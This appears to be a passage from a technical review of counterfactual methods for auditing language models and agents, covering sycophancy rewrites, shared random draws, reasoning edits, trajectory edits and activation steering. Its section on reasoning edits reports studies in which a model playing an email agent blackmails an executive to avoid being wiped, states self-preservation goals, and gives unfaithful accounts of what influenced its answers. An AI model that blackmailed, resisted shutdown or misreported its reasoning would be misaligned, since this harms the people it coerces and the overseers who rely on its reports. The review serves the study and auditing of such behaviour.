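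The same difficulty arises when the audited model wrote part of the conversation. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a pipeline for detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A language model rewrites the conversation without the user's stated opinion, and a fresh copy of the audited model answers the last message. The rewriter is told to remove the opinion and never to reverse it, so the comparison is with a neutral request. But if the audited model had already agreed with the user in an earlier reply, that reply would still reveal the opinion. Rewriting it as well would put words in the transcript that the audited model never wrote.

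### Sharing the random draws

Regenerating a reply introduces chance differences, because a language model draws each token at random from a list of probabilities. An auditor who can read those probabilities can reduce this variation by using the same draws for both versions. In the Gumbel-max method, the program draws a random number *u*(*t*) for each possible token *t* from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and picks the token with the highest value of

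log *p*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

Each token *t* then has probability *p*(*t*) of being chosen. After an edit, the auditor recomputes the probabilities but keeps the old values of *u*.

For example, suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the draws are 0.2 and 0.5. The scores are −0.31 and −0.42, so the model answers "yes". If an edit raises the probability of "yes" to 0.7, the answer must stay the same. If the edit instead lowers it to 0.5, the scores become −0.49 and −0.19, and the answer changes to "no".

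Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, tried this on a story Llama 3 8B wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue from there. With new random draws, the story diverged after a few words. With the original draws, the next sentence was identical, but Maeve later wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship also changed the story, so the happy ending is not evidence that the model favours the name Maeve.

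If nobody saved the random draws used to generate the text, an auditor can infer them from the text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2024), Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues sample draws that give each observed token the highest score at its position. Many sets of draws meet this condition, so one original text has many possible counterfactuals.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, share draws between different models that answer the same question. The same algebra applies to one model that answers two versions of a prompt. If *R*₁ and *R*₀ are the scores of the two answers, then

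Var(*R*₁ − *R*₀ with separate draws) = Var(*R*₁ − *R*₀ with shared draws) + 2 Cov(*R*₁, *R*₀ with shared draws)

The average difference is the same with shared or independent draws, but shared draws make the estimate less noisy whenever they push both scores in the same direction. On standard benchmarks, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions with shared draws.

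The flip rate, by contrast, depends on the draws. Suppose a model says "yes" to the man's version of a case 60% of the time and to the woman's version 50% of the time. With separate draws, the two answers differ in half of all pairs. With shared draws, they differ in only 10%, always in the man's favour. The net effect is 10 points in both cases. An auditor who reports a flip rate from sampled answers should therefore say whether the draws were separate or shared.

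### What shared draws leave open

The Gumbel-max method is only one way to turn random numbers into tokens, and other methods can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an edit changes them to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A simpler sampler lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.65, this sampler picks B before the edit and C afterwards. The Gumbel-max method would never switch from B to C here, because their probabilities rose by the same factor. As with the two image models that turned men into women, the model's output can't show which counterfactual is right, however much of it is collected. Ravfogel and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel-max method by its simplicity and its long use in the study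 of decisions.

Each draw is also tied to a position in the text, so if the new name adds one token, every later draw applies to a different word than before. Once the two versions differ by a word, the model also computes new probabilities for everything that follows. Ravfogel and colleagues found that small differences in tokens quickly accumulate into large differences in meaning, even with the same noise. An audit that shares draws between versions therefore still needs a paraphrase baseline.

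The auditor still has to decide which text to keep fixed. Chatzi and colleagues tested two rules on 114 fictional people invented by Llama 3 8B. The model listed each person's attributes in a fixed order, with sex before marital status, occupation and income. The researchers changed the sex, then regenerated either the income alone or everything after the sex. Under both rules, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men. The changes varied more under the second rule because a new occupation could bring a new salary. The original men and women had the same median income, so comparing the medians would have missed this pattern.

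### Inserting sentences into a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers edit this reasoning to find out which steps influence the result, usually by inserting a sentence of their own. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these sentences give misleading results because the model would not have written them.

The main test adapts a scenario from earlier research by Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. The emails say that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair. A second scenario tests whistleblowing.

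The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern, considering consequences, proposing an alternative, pausing or questioning the plan. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from a different model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in another run. For the on-policy version, they had the model continue its reasoning from the chosen point many times and kept sentences with the intended meaning. The model then continued from the inserted sentence.

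The handwritten and borrowed sentences had effects close to zero on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had larger effects. For some targets they eliminated the behaviour completely, but the average reduction was smaller.

Macar and colleagues also looked at the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see whether the reasoning changed course. They repeated this test on mathematics problems.

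| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
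| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

### Do resampled sentences work because the model wrote them?

Macar and colleagues argue that handwritten sentences have weak effects because they fit the context badly, so the model ignores or soon overrides them. The table only partly supports this. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the handwritten sentences, twice the share for resampled ones, but it changed its plan almost equally often after both kinds (64.7% and 67.4%). The sentences it ignored immediately therefore cannot explain most of the difference in final blackmail rates, though the model may have returned to its old plan later.

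The resampled sentences may also have had different content. One handwritten expression of doubt was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A resampled one, "However, that's speculative," followed an idea about getting Kyle's passcode from his lover and identified what was wrong with that idea. One of the sample insertions meant to make the model pause was "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess," which also proposes an action the model could take instead of blackmail. A resampled sentence can therefore be a compound treatment too, because if a sentence like this prevents blackmail, the auditor can't tell whether the pause or the proposal was responsible.

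In another experiment, an agent that could see the model's token probabilities wrote the sentences, but they still had less effect than the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues infer that matching the model's distribution matters more than the probability of the individual tokens. But a difference in content could equally explain the result, since the agent's sentences may have been fluent but vague.

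An auditor could separate the two explanations by rewording each resampled sentence by hand while keeping its content. If the reworded sentence has the same effect, the effect comes from the sentence's content rather than its origin. Sentences from the same batch that express no doubt would provide a baseline, because they are just as natural at that point in the text.

The mixture is acceptable for some purposes. Resampling estimates the average effect of doubt across the ways this model would usually express it here. That average is useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but less useful for finding out whether doubt itself, apart from any new plan, deters blackmail.

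The mathematics results also count against a general rule. In those tests, the model ignored resampled sentences far more often than handwritten ones, although the resampled sentences scored slightly higher on a separate scale of how much the reasoning changed. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. The model may also tend to disregard the kinds of doubt it often writes about its own algebra.

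### Content that returns after deletion

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning can also fail because the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues measured this with a resilience score. They cut the reasoning at a sentence, had the model continue, and searched the new text for a sentence with a similar meaning. If they found one, they cut there and repeated the process. The score is the number of rounds the content survived.

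Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. To measure their influence, the researchers compared outcomes with the original sentence to outcomes in runs where nothing similar ever reappeared. The KL divergence between the two was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. When the researchers allowed deleted content to return, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important.

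The result for plans is partly circular. A run in which nothing like "threaten to expose Kyle's affair" ever appears is very unlikely to end in blackmail, so selecting such runs almost guarantees a difference. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model can blackmail Kyle without mentioning its survival. It suggests that statements about self-preservation do not drive the decision in this scenario. But a motive can influence a model without appearing in its text, and Macar and colleagues do not claim to have ruled that out.

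### Moving reasoning to another prompt

An auditor can also keep the model's reasoning and change the prompt. Macar and colleagues gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

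Macar and colleagues then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first sentence of that reasoning, and had the model complete the response 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Without the hint, the model did not immediately reject the biased reasoning, so they describe the hint's effect as a series of small nudges.

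However, they chose only reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. Any text that leads to B will make B more likely as the model reads more of it, whether or not a hint influenced the text. The missing control is reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If that reasoning raised the share of B answers just as gradually, the rise would show how reasoning leads to an answer in general, not how a hint works. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was also 30% less common with a hint, and this finding doesn't depend on the selection because it covers all the reasoning they collected.

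The same approach can help locate demographic bias. With the hiring prompts from Karvonen and Marks' study, differences in the sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men, averaged over eight résumés. An auditor who froze the reasoning and changed only the name would have missed most of that gap.

### A changed fact beside an unchanged conclusion

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) edited a single fact inside a model's reasoning. Two small Qwen models had to move log files to an archive without touching any locked ones. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. Each model reasoned about the two versions separately and chose a command.

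With this reasoning, neither model ever moved the locked file. The researchers then kept the history in which the file was locked but changed the reasoning. In one test, they reversed every explicit statement their program found about that file's lock, changing "locked" to "unlocked". In the other, they replaced the reasoning with what the model had written for the version in which the file was unlocked.

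| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B moved the locked file | Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0 of 114 | 0 of 104 |
| Its own, with the lock statements reversed | 0 of 107 | 0 of 78 |
| Written for the unlocked version | 43 of 114 | 41 of 104 |

Reversing the statements made the forbidden command more probable, by about a quarter as much as the full substitution did. As a control, the researchers put the same words in capital letters, which changed the tokens but not the meaning. This had almost no effect.

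But the edited reasoning contradicted itself. In one example, it listed "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)" and then concluded that the only unlocked file was the report. The model had worked out its plan while the file was locked, and the edit left that plan in place. The zeros in the second row therefore show that changing the stated fact has little effect once the conclusions drawn from it are fixed. The lock may still have mattered to the decision.

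The full substitution avoids the contradiction within the reasoning, but it introduces every difference between the two texts. It also conflicts with the history, in which the file is still locked.

The pairs also let Mouseli and Moayedi test the effect of changing only the lock in the history. When Qwen3-8B wrote new reasoning for each version, it moved the file in 45 of the 114 unlocked histories and in none of the locked ones. When they held the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. An auditor who held the reasoning fixed would have concluded that the lock hardly mattered, although it determined whether the model moved the file in 45 pairs.

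## Can one event in an agent's run be changed alone?

An agent that works with files, websites or accounts changes them as it goes, so each of its actions affects what it sees next. Its run, or trajectory, is a sequence of observations, actions and tool results. If *h*ₜ is everything the agent has seen and done by step *t*, and *E*ₜ is the state of its environment, then

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ) and *E*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*E*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

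where π is the way the agent chooses an action and *f* is the way the environment responds. The agent then observes part of the new environment, which it adds to its history. If an auditor changes one tool result, the input to every later action changes too, and those actions can change the environment.

In this invented run, a shop's support agent deals with a complaint about a broken kettle.

1. The agent looks up the customer, and the tool returns "customer since 2015".
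2. It opens the order list, which shows 30 orders going back to 2015.
3. It refunds the kettle without asking for a photograph.
4. It writes to the customer to confirm.

An auditor suspects that the agent trusts long-standing customers more, and changes the first result to "customer since 2026". The auditor can then continue the run in three ways.

- **Replay the old remainder.** The auditor keeps the order list and asks the agent to make the refund decision again. This tests whether that decision depends on the date, given everything else the agent saw. But the record now describes a customer who joined in 2026 and placed orders in 2015.
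- **Let the agent continue.** The auditor discards everything after the edited result, and the agent carries on with the real tools. This measures the effect of reading a different date, which is what an audit of faulty or tampered tools needs. But the shop's database still says 2015, so the agent will see the old date if it checks again.
- **Rebuild the environment.** The auditor changes the date in the database, deletes the older orders and starts the run again. This shows how the agent treats new customers, but the result includes the effect of a short order history.

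The first rule measures a direct effect, as freezing a chatbot's replies does, and the third measures a total effect, as regenerating them does. The second mixes the two, because it lets the later actions change while holding fixed the facts they are based on. Under the last two rules, the auditor has to undo the original run's actions, or the agent may find that the shop has already refunded the kettle.

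### How quickly do runs diverge?

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, measured the divergence while studying a common error in an agent that browsed live websites. The agent, a small Qwen model, had to pick each action from a list, but in 32.6% of cases it named an action that wasn't on the list. They wanted pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent made this error, so they took runs that began with a valid action, removed that action from the list and let the agent continue.

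The agent made the error in only 38% of the edited runs, and the two runs in a pair soon had little in common.

| Steps after the edit | Pairs choosing the same action | Overlap between the two pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

The overlap is the number of distinct words that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either. Two pages with 100 distinct words each and an overlap of 0.52 would share about 68 words, some of them probably from menus that appear across the whole site.

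After one step, the agent is usually on a different page in each run, so comparing the runs step by step is uninformative. If the agent clicks "Add to basket" in one run and "Filters" in the other, the auditor can't tell whether the edit changed how the agent decides or only the options it had.

These figures may overstate how much runs diverge after a subtler edit. Removing the chosen action forces the agent to do something else, whereas changing one word in a tool result may not. Aghzal and colleagues also give no figures for two unedited runs, which could differ because of random sampling or because a live website changed between visits. But even a subtle edit can make two runs diverge once it changes one action. The auditor can still compare the first decision after the edit, when the rest of the history is identical, or the final outcomes over many runs.

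### Whole runs with and without a skill

Another option is to make the change before the run starts, then match the changed and unchanged runs by what the agent was trying to do. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, do this for skills, which are short documents that tell an agent how to use a tool or do a type of task. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 software tasks, once with a relevant skill and once without. A program divides each run into phases, such as exploring the project, writing code and testing it, and aligns the phases of the two runs. It then matches passages of reasoning with similar wording and records where the actions that follow them differ.

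The skills raised the test pass rate by only 0.3 percentage points on average. Without a skill, the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests on 37 of the tasks, so there was little room for improvement. But the program found 696 differences in behaviour and assigned 522 labels for five types of influence. The runs with skills also used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the runs without them.

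Zhou, Liu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, not "a causal estimand in the Pearl or Rubin sense". It holds the task and the model fixed, but not the random sampling or any hidden changes to the platform. With one run per condition, we don't know how many of the 696 differences would also appear between two runs without the skill. Running each task twice without the skill would give that baseline.

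Chance explains some labels better than others. "Surface anchoring" means that the agent copied a phrase from the skill into code where it doesn't work, and that the phrase is absent from the other run. Random variation would seldom produce this combination. "Redundant exploration" means that the agent did extra work and ended up with much the same code, which could easily happen without a skill.

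### Rearranging the stored history

Auditors can avoid the alignment problem by editing only the agent's record of earlier attempts and keeping the new question the same. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) developed this method for agents that learn from logged results. Suppose the log records a score of 0.9 for strategy A, then 0.1 for strategy B, and the agent chooses A for the next task. Auditors can rearrange the log to tell whether the agent chose A for its score, its name or its position as the first record.

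| Change to the log | Agent that follows scores | Agent that prefers the name "A" | Agent that takes the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A |
| Swap the two scores | B | A | A |
| Reorder the records, each with its own score | A | A | B |
| Exchange the names in both the log and the new question | A, now called "B" | B, now called "A" | A, now called "B" |

A fourth rearrangement moves the names while the scores stay in place, which changes both the pairing and the order.

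Xu and colleagues ask each question twice under each condition to correct for randomness. From the average disagreement between the two conditions, they subtract the average disagreement between repeats of the same condition. If the conditions disagree 40% of the time and the repeats 10%, the corrected response is 0.30. Reordering also serves as a baseline for swapping, much as a paraphrase does for a gender swap, because the two rearranged logs list the scores in the same sequence and differ only in which strategy each score is paired with.

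In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose among four strategies for sampling training data after reading logs of 24 earlier results. Over 48 sets of logs, swapping scores produced a response of 0.81, while reordering the records and exchanging the names each produced 0.00. GPT-6 Astra always chose the strategy with the highest average score in the log.

Xu and colleagues trained pairs of small programs that made identical choices from the original logs, so ordinary testing could not have told them apart. Reordering the records never changed the choices of one program in each pair, but it changed between 54% and 80% of the other's.

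They also let the agent act for several steps after reading the log, and compared only its first choice and its final result. In a planning task, GPT-6 Astra read a log of eight past results, ran three new experiments and submitted one of 96 possible configurations. Swapping the scores in the log changed the first experiment (a response of 0.71) and the final submission (0.88). The average test score fell from 0.62 to 0.36, so the three new experiments did not make up for the swapped scores.

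The agent recovered better when it was fixing bugs. Swapping the scores changed its first choice of patch 60% of the time but its final choice only 17% of the time, probably because a failed test quickly exposes a bad patch. An auditor would have needed to check both choices to see how much the scores influenced the agent and how much of that influence lasted.

The logs in these experiments are simple enough to rearrange without creating contradictions. A real agent's history would also contain remarks such as "A has worked best so far", and swapping the scores would leave those remarks in place.

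### Changing how many steps remain

An auditor can also keep the whole history fixed and change only how many actions the agent has left. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing What to Observe*, call this a budget-paired audit. In their example, an agent must answer a two-choice question from a form it can read only one region at a time. One field shows which of two price tables applies.

With two reads left, the agent should open that field and then the correct table, which always reveals the answer. With one read left, it should open one of the tables. That table is the right one half the time, and the agent can guess when it isn't, so its expected accuracy is ½ + ½ × ½, or 75%. If it opened the field instead, it would see no price and would have to guess, with 50% accuracy.

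An agent that opens the field first out of habit looks like a good planner when it has two reads. Only the second condition shows that it is acting out of habit. The main comparison covers only the first choice from the same starting point, so the runs cannot diverge beforehand.

Liu and colleagues tested five open models on 40 such pairs, described in text. No model switched correctly in any pair, and most opened the field regardless of the budget. In a separate test, GPT-5 mini switched correctly in all 48 pairs when given both an image of the form and a map of its regions. GPT-4.1 switched correctly in 44 of 48 pairs when given only the map, but in none when given the image as well. The five open models' shared failure is weaker evidence about models in general than it appears, because all five have language components derived from Qwen and had to answer without reasoning first.

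For longer runs, Liu and colleagues compare each action with the best one available from the agent's own history, which removes the need for a second run. Let *V*(*H*) be the expected accuracy if the agent acts perfectly from history *H* onwards, and *Q*(*H*, *a*) the expected accuracy if it takes action *a* first and acts perfectly afterwards. The loss from that action is

*V*(*H*) − *Q*(*H*, *a*)

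If the field points to table A and the agent uses its last read on table B, its expected accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, a loss of 50 points. On average, the losses from all the reads and from the final answer add up to the agent's total shortfall from perfect play.

Three of the open models also did a harder task with three reads. They lost less than 1 percentage point on the first read but 22 to 27 points on the next two together, so testing only the first choice would have missed most of their mistakes. The calculation requires a task simple enough that every possible continuation can be worked out, which rules out a live website.

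### Keeping the meaning of an action

These designs avoid editing the middle of a run, but some questions require it. An agent's old actions can mean something else when replayed after the edit. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which the agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The auditor wants to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to confront the animal.

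Sharing the random draws between the two versions makes the token "2" more likely in the second, since the agent chose it in the first. This predicts that an agent cautious enough to hide from a bear would walk up to a lion. Pona and colleagues carry over the meaning of the action instead of the token:

1. Label the observed action, for example as cautious, and infer the hidden background that would produce this label.
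2. Use that background to predict the label in the new situation.
3. Choose among the new actions according to how well they fit the label and how likely the model is to take them.

If *s*′ is the new situation and *y*′ the predicted label, the probability of action *a*′ in the last step is

P(*a*′ | *y*′, *s*′) = P(*y*′ | *s*′, *a*′) P(*a*′ | *s*′) / P(*y*′ | *s*′)

Suppose the model runs from the lion with probability 0.2, confronts it with probability 0.5 and hides with probability 0.3. If the predicted label is "cautious", confronting the lion is ruled out, and the probabilities of running and hiding become 0.4 and 0.6. The method needs only samples of the model's output, so an auditor can use it even when the model's token probabilities are unavailable.

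Pona and colleagues tested it on 250 short biographies written by GPT-2 XL after altering the model's activations to make the subjects female. With shared random draws, the subject's profession changed in 40% of cases, compared with 4% when they used profession as the label.

The low figure is unsurprising because the method favours texts that keep the original profession. Holding the profession fixed may also hide an effect the auditor is looking for. If a model turns a surgeon into a nurse when the person is changed from a man to a woman, that change is part of the total effect of gender. The auditor therefore has to choose a label that matches the estimand. For a web agent, a label such as "search for the product" could make replay more sensible, since the agent can usually still search after the original button has disappeared.

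### Correcting a single step

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, look for the step that made an agent's run fail by changing a step and letting the agent continue from there. A language model proposes three small corrections to the step, and the later steps are recomputed for each one. If at least one correction turns the failure into a success, the step counts as causally responsible. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on mathematics, programming and web-search tasks. However, the reported passes and failures for the programming tasks add up to more than the number of tasks.

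The experiment's design makes a repair weak evidence about the cause of a failure. The prompt for the repairs included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Leaving out the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on one web-search benchmark and 6 on the other. On those two benchmarks, no program could re-run the search, so a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. A manual check found that 91% of the repairs the model had accepted on one benchmark and 86% on the other were real.

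When the agent generates the later steps afresh, a repair can also happen by chance. If a failed run would succeed 20% of the time when resumed from a given step with no correction, at least one of three attempts would succeed 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the time. The method would often identify a harmless step as the cause of the failure. Resuming the run three times from the same step without changing anything would show how much of the repair rate is due to chance.

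Like the tools for explaining decisions, CausalFlow searches for edits that flip the outcome, so its repair rate does not measure how much a particular tool result matters.

### Removing an item and running the model again

The simplest edit is to delete a piece of information and see whether the answer changes. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, call this the "reference standard" for measuring influence. They gave models questions with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a tool's output. When a model gave that answer, they removed the information and asked again four times. They counted the information as influential if the same answer appeared at most once, and as not influential if it appeared three or four times. They left out cases where it appeared twice.

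Four repeats leave considerable room for error. If a model would give the answer half the time without the information, there is a 31% chance (5/16) that it will give the answer at most once in four attempts, and the information will then count as influential.

Models' answers about what they relied on are unreliable, although asking for them would take much less work. The researchers asked eleven leading models to end each response by naming any information that had influenced it. Nine named an influential user suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The average of each model's accuracy on influential suggestions and its accuracy on non-influential ones was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50.

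Zhou, Sang and colleagues then trained models on statements corrected to match the results of the re-runs. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86 for user suggestions. It barely helped with notes in the system prompt, which the training had not covered. An auditor would therefore still need re-runs to check statements about any new kind of information.

Re-running takes a lot of compute for agents, because the number of re-runs grows with the number of items. A run with 40 tool results would need 160 re-runs under the four-repeat rule. Removing information is also harder than it was in these tests, where the information accompanied a single question and no later step referred to it. In an agent's run, information from a removed tool result can remain in the agent's notes, its later actions and the results of other tools.

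In a test of their web agent, Aghzal and colleagues added random noise to the model's internal representation of the action list. The noise changed the agent's choice only when the list was the only source of the item it had chosen. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same item earlier in the run, and it recovered the item from its history.

Duplicate information can also make the test misleading. If two tools report that a customer joined in 2015, removing either result alone may not change what the agent does, so the test will count both as not influential even if removing both would change it. The auditor has to remove them together, along with every later mention of the date. With 40 tool results there are 780 possible pairs, so the auditor needs to work out which results overlap before running the test.

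## Can an auditor change the model's internal state instead?

Auditors who can run a model on their own hardware can leave the input unchanged and use activation steering to change how the model represents it.

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, its activation. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, describes the usual way of finding a steering vector. An auditor who wanted to steer a model towards "female" would follow these steps:

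1. Collect pairs of prompts that differ in the attribute, such as short biographies of women and matching biographies of men.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activation at one layer, usually for the last token.
3. Subtract the men's average from the women's average. The difference is the steering vector **v**.
4. While the model processes a CV, replace each activation **h** at that layer with **h** + α**v**.

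A strength α of 1 shifts the activation by the average difference between the two groups. A larger α pushes it further, and a negative one pushes it towards "male". Karvonen and Marks found their directions for race and sex in much the same way, but used them to remove the attribute rather than switch it.

Steering appeals to auditors because the CV stays the same, so no unusual name, corrected typo or clumsy phrase can explain a changed decision. But the auditor has to assume that **v** encodes only the target attribute, and that **h** + α**v** is a state the model could enter while reading a real CV.

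### What else does the direction carry?

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the second is 1 for a nurse and 0 for anyone else. If 80% of the women in the contrasting prompts are nurses but only 20% of the men are, the average activations are (1, 0.8) for women and (0, 0.2) for men, and the steering vector is their difference, (1, 0.6). Adding it to the activation for a male engineer, (0, 0), gives (1, 0.6). Both assumptions fail here because the vector changes the applicant's profession along with his sex and produces a value of 0.6, which no real CV would.

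Prompts with equal shares of nurses would give the vector (1, 0), but the auditor would have to think of every such association in advance. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a warning sign in the activations. The best they found was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of **v** divided by the total variance within the two groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, it correlated strongly (r = 0.76) with how much the model's preferences shifted as steering became stronger. In synthetic data with a known true direction, a high ratio also meant the vector was close to that direction.

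But the unwanted factors in the synthetic data varied at random. A factor that regularly accompanies the target can raise the ratio. In the example above, the ratio is 4.25 with the unbalanced prompts and 2 with balanced prompts, where half of each group are nurses, although only the balanced prompts give the right vector. A high ratio therefore suggests that steering will have an effect, but not that the effect is due to sex alone.

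### Natural parts, unnatural whole

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines whether interventions on activations leave a model in states it would enter on its own. It starts with a proof about activation patching, a related method that copies part of one input's activation into another's.

Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius *r*, with coordinates measured from its centre. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both natural, since they lie on the edge. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) produces (*r*, *r*). This point is √(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2 from the centre, which puts it outside the disc, about 41% further out than the edge.

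The lender's impossible row likewise combined an ordinary age with an ordinary length of employment. If the points are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of random pairs produce a patch outside it. But Grant and colleagues prove that, among shapes without dents or holes, only a box aligned with the coordinates keeps every patch inside. In a box, any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others, which is seldom true of related attributes.

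They then measured three kinds of intervention on language models:

- **Adding a difference of means**, which is steering with α = 1.
- **Rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder**, a network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features. Here the researchers changed no features and only compared the rebuilt activations with the originals.
- **Distributed alignment search**, which learns which part of an activation holds a given variable and swaps that part between two inputs.

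For each of the three methods, the earth mover's distance measures roughly how far the altered activations would have to move to match a set of natural ones. All three distances were larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The first and third methods can produce unnatural activations even when the model gives the intended answers, so an intended answer doesn't show that the internal state was natural.

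### When does an unnatural state matter?

Some of these differences are harmless because they don't change what later layers compute. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, and the unnatural part **d** satisfies *W***d** = 0, then *W*(**h** + **d**) = *W***h** and nothing downstream changes. If later layers use only the sign of a number, raising it from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if 5 never occurs naturally. Whether a difference is harmless also depends on the claim being made. An auditor who reports only decisions can ignore a difference that changes the intermediate layers but not the output, while a researcher describing how the model reaches its decision cannot.

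A difference is harmful if it activates a part of the network that is inactive in normal use. Grant and colleagues show this with a network that computes three hidden units from four input numbers and adds the units up. The network outputs class A if the total is above zero and class B otherwise.

- Unit 1 = max(0, 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ + 0.5*x*₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = max(0, *x*₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄)

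Each class has two natural inputs. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
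| Second class B input, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both class B inputs into class A, but in the first case the whole total comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The result shows what an otherwise unused unit does, although it appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues then moved the steered state to the nearest mixture of the two natural class A inputs. Unit 3 switched off and the answer returned to B, which they take as evidence that the unnatural state caused the change. That mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the class A inputs. Its total is also 0, so the network doesn't classify even this average as A. Staying close to an average therefore doesn't guarantee a natural state.

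An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context value influences whether the output is a third class, C. This value has to exceed 1.25 before the natural inputs produce C, but 0.75 is enough for the first steered input. An auditor who tested the vector only in contexts with low values would see nothing wrong. In an audit, the equivalent would be a vector that seems to work as intended with one set of job postings but not with another.

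### Training the intervention to stay close

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the alignment search. For each swap, they find natural activations that already have the intended values and average them to get a target, **h***. If **ĥ** is the altered activation, the penalty is

½‖**ĥ** − **h***‖² − ½cos(**ĥ**, **h***)

which is smallest when the two coincide. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. In a synthetic task, training with the penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training, and accuracy was above 99% either way. The alignments also transferred better to classes they had not been trained on.

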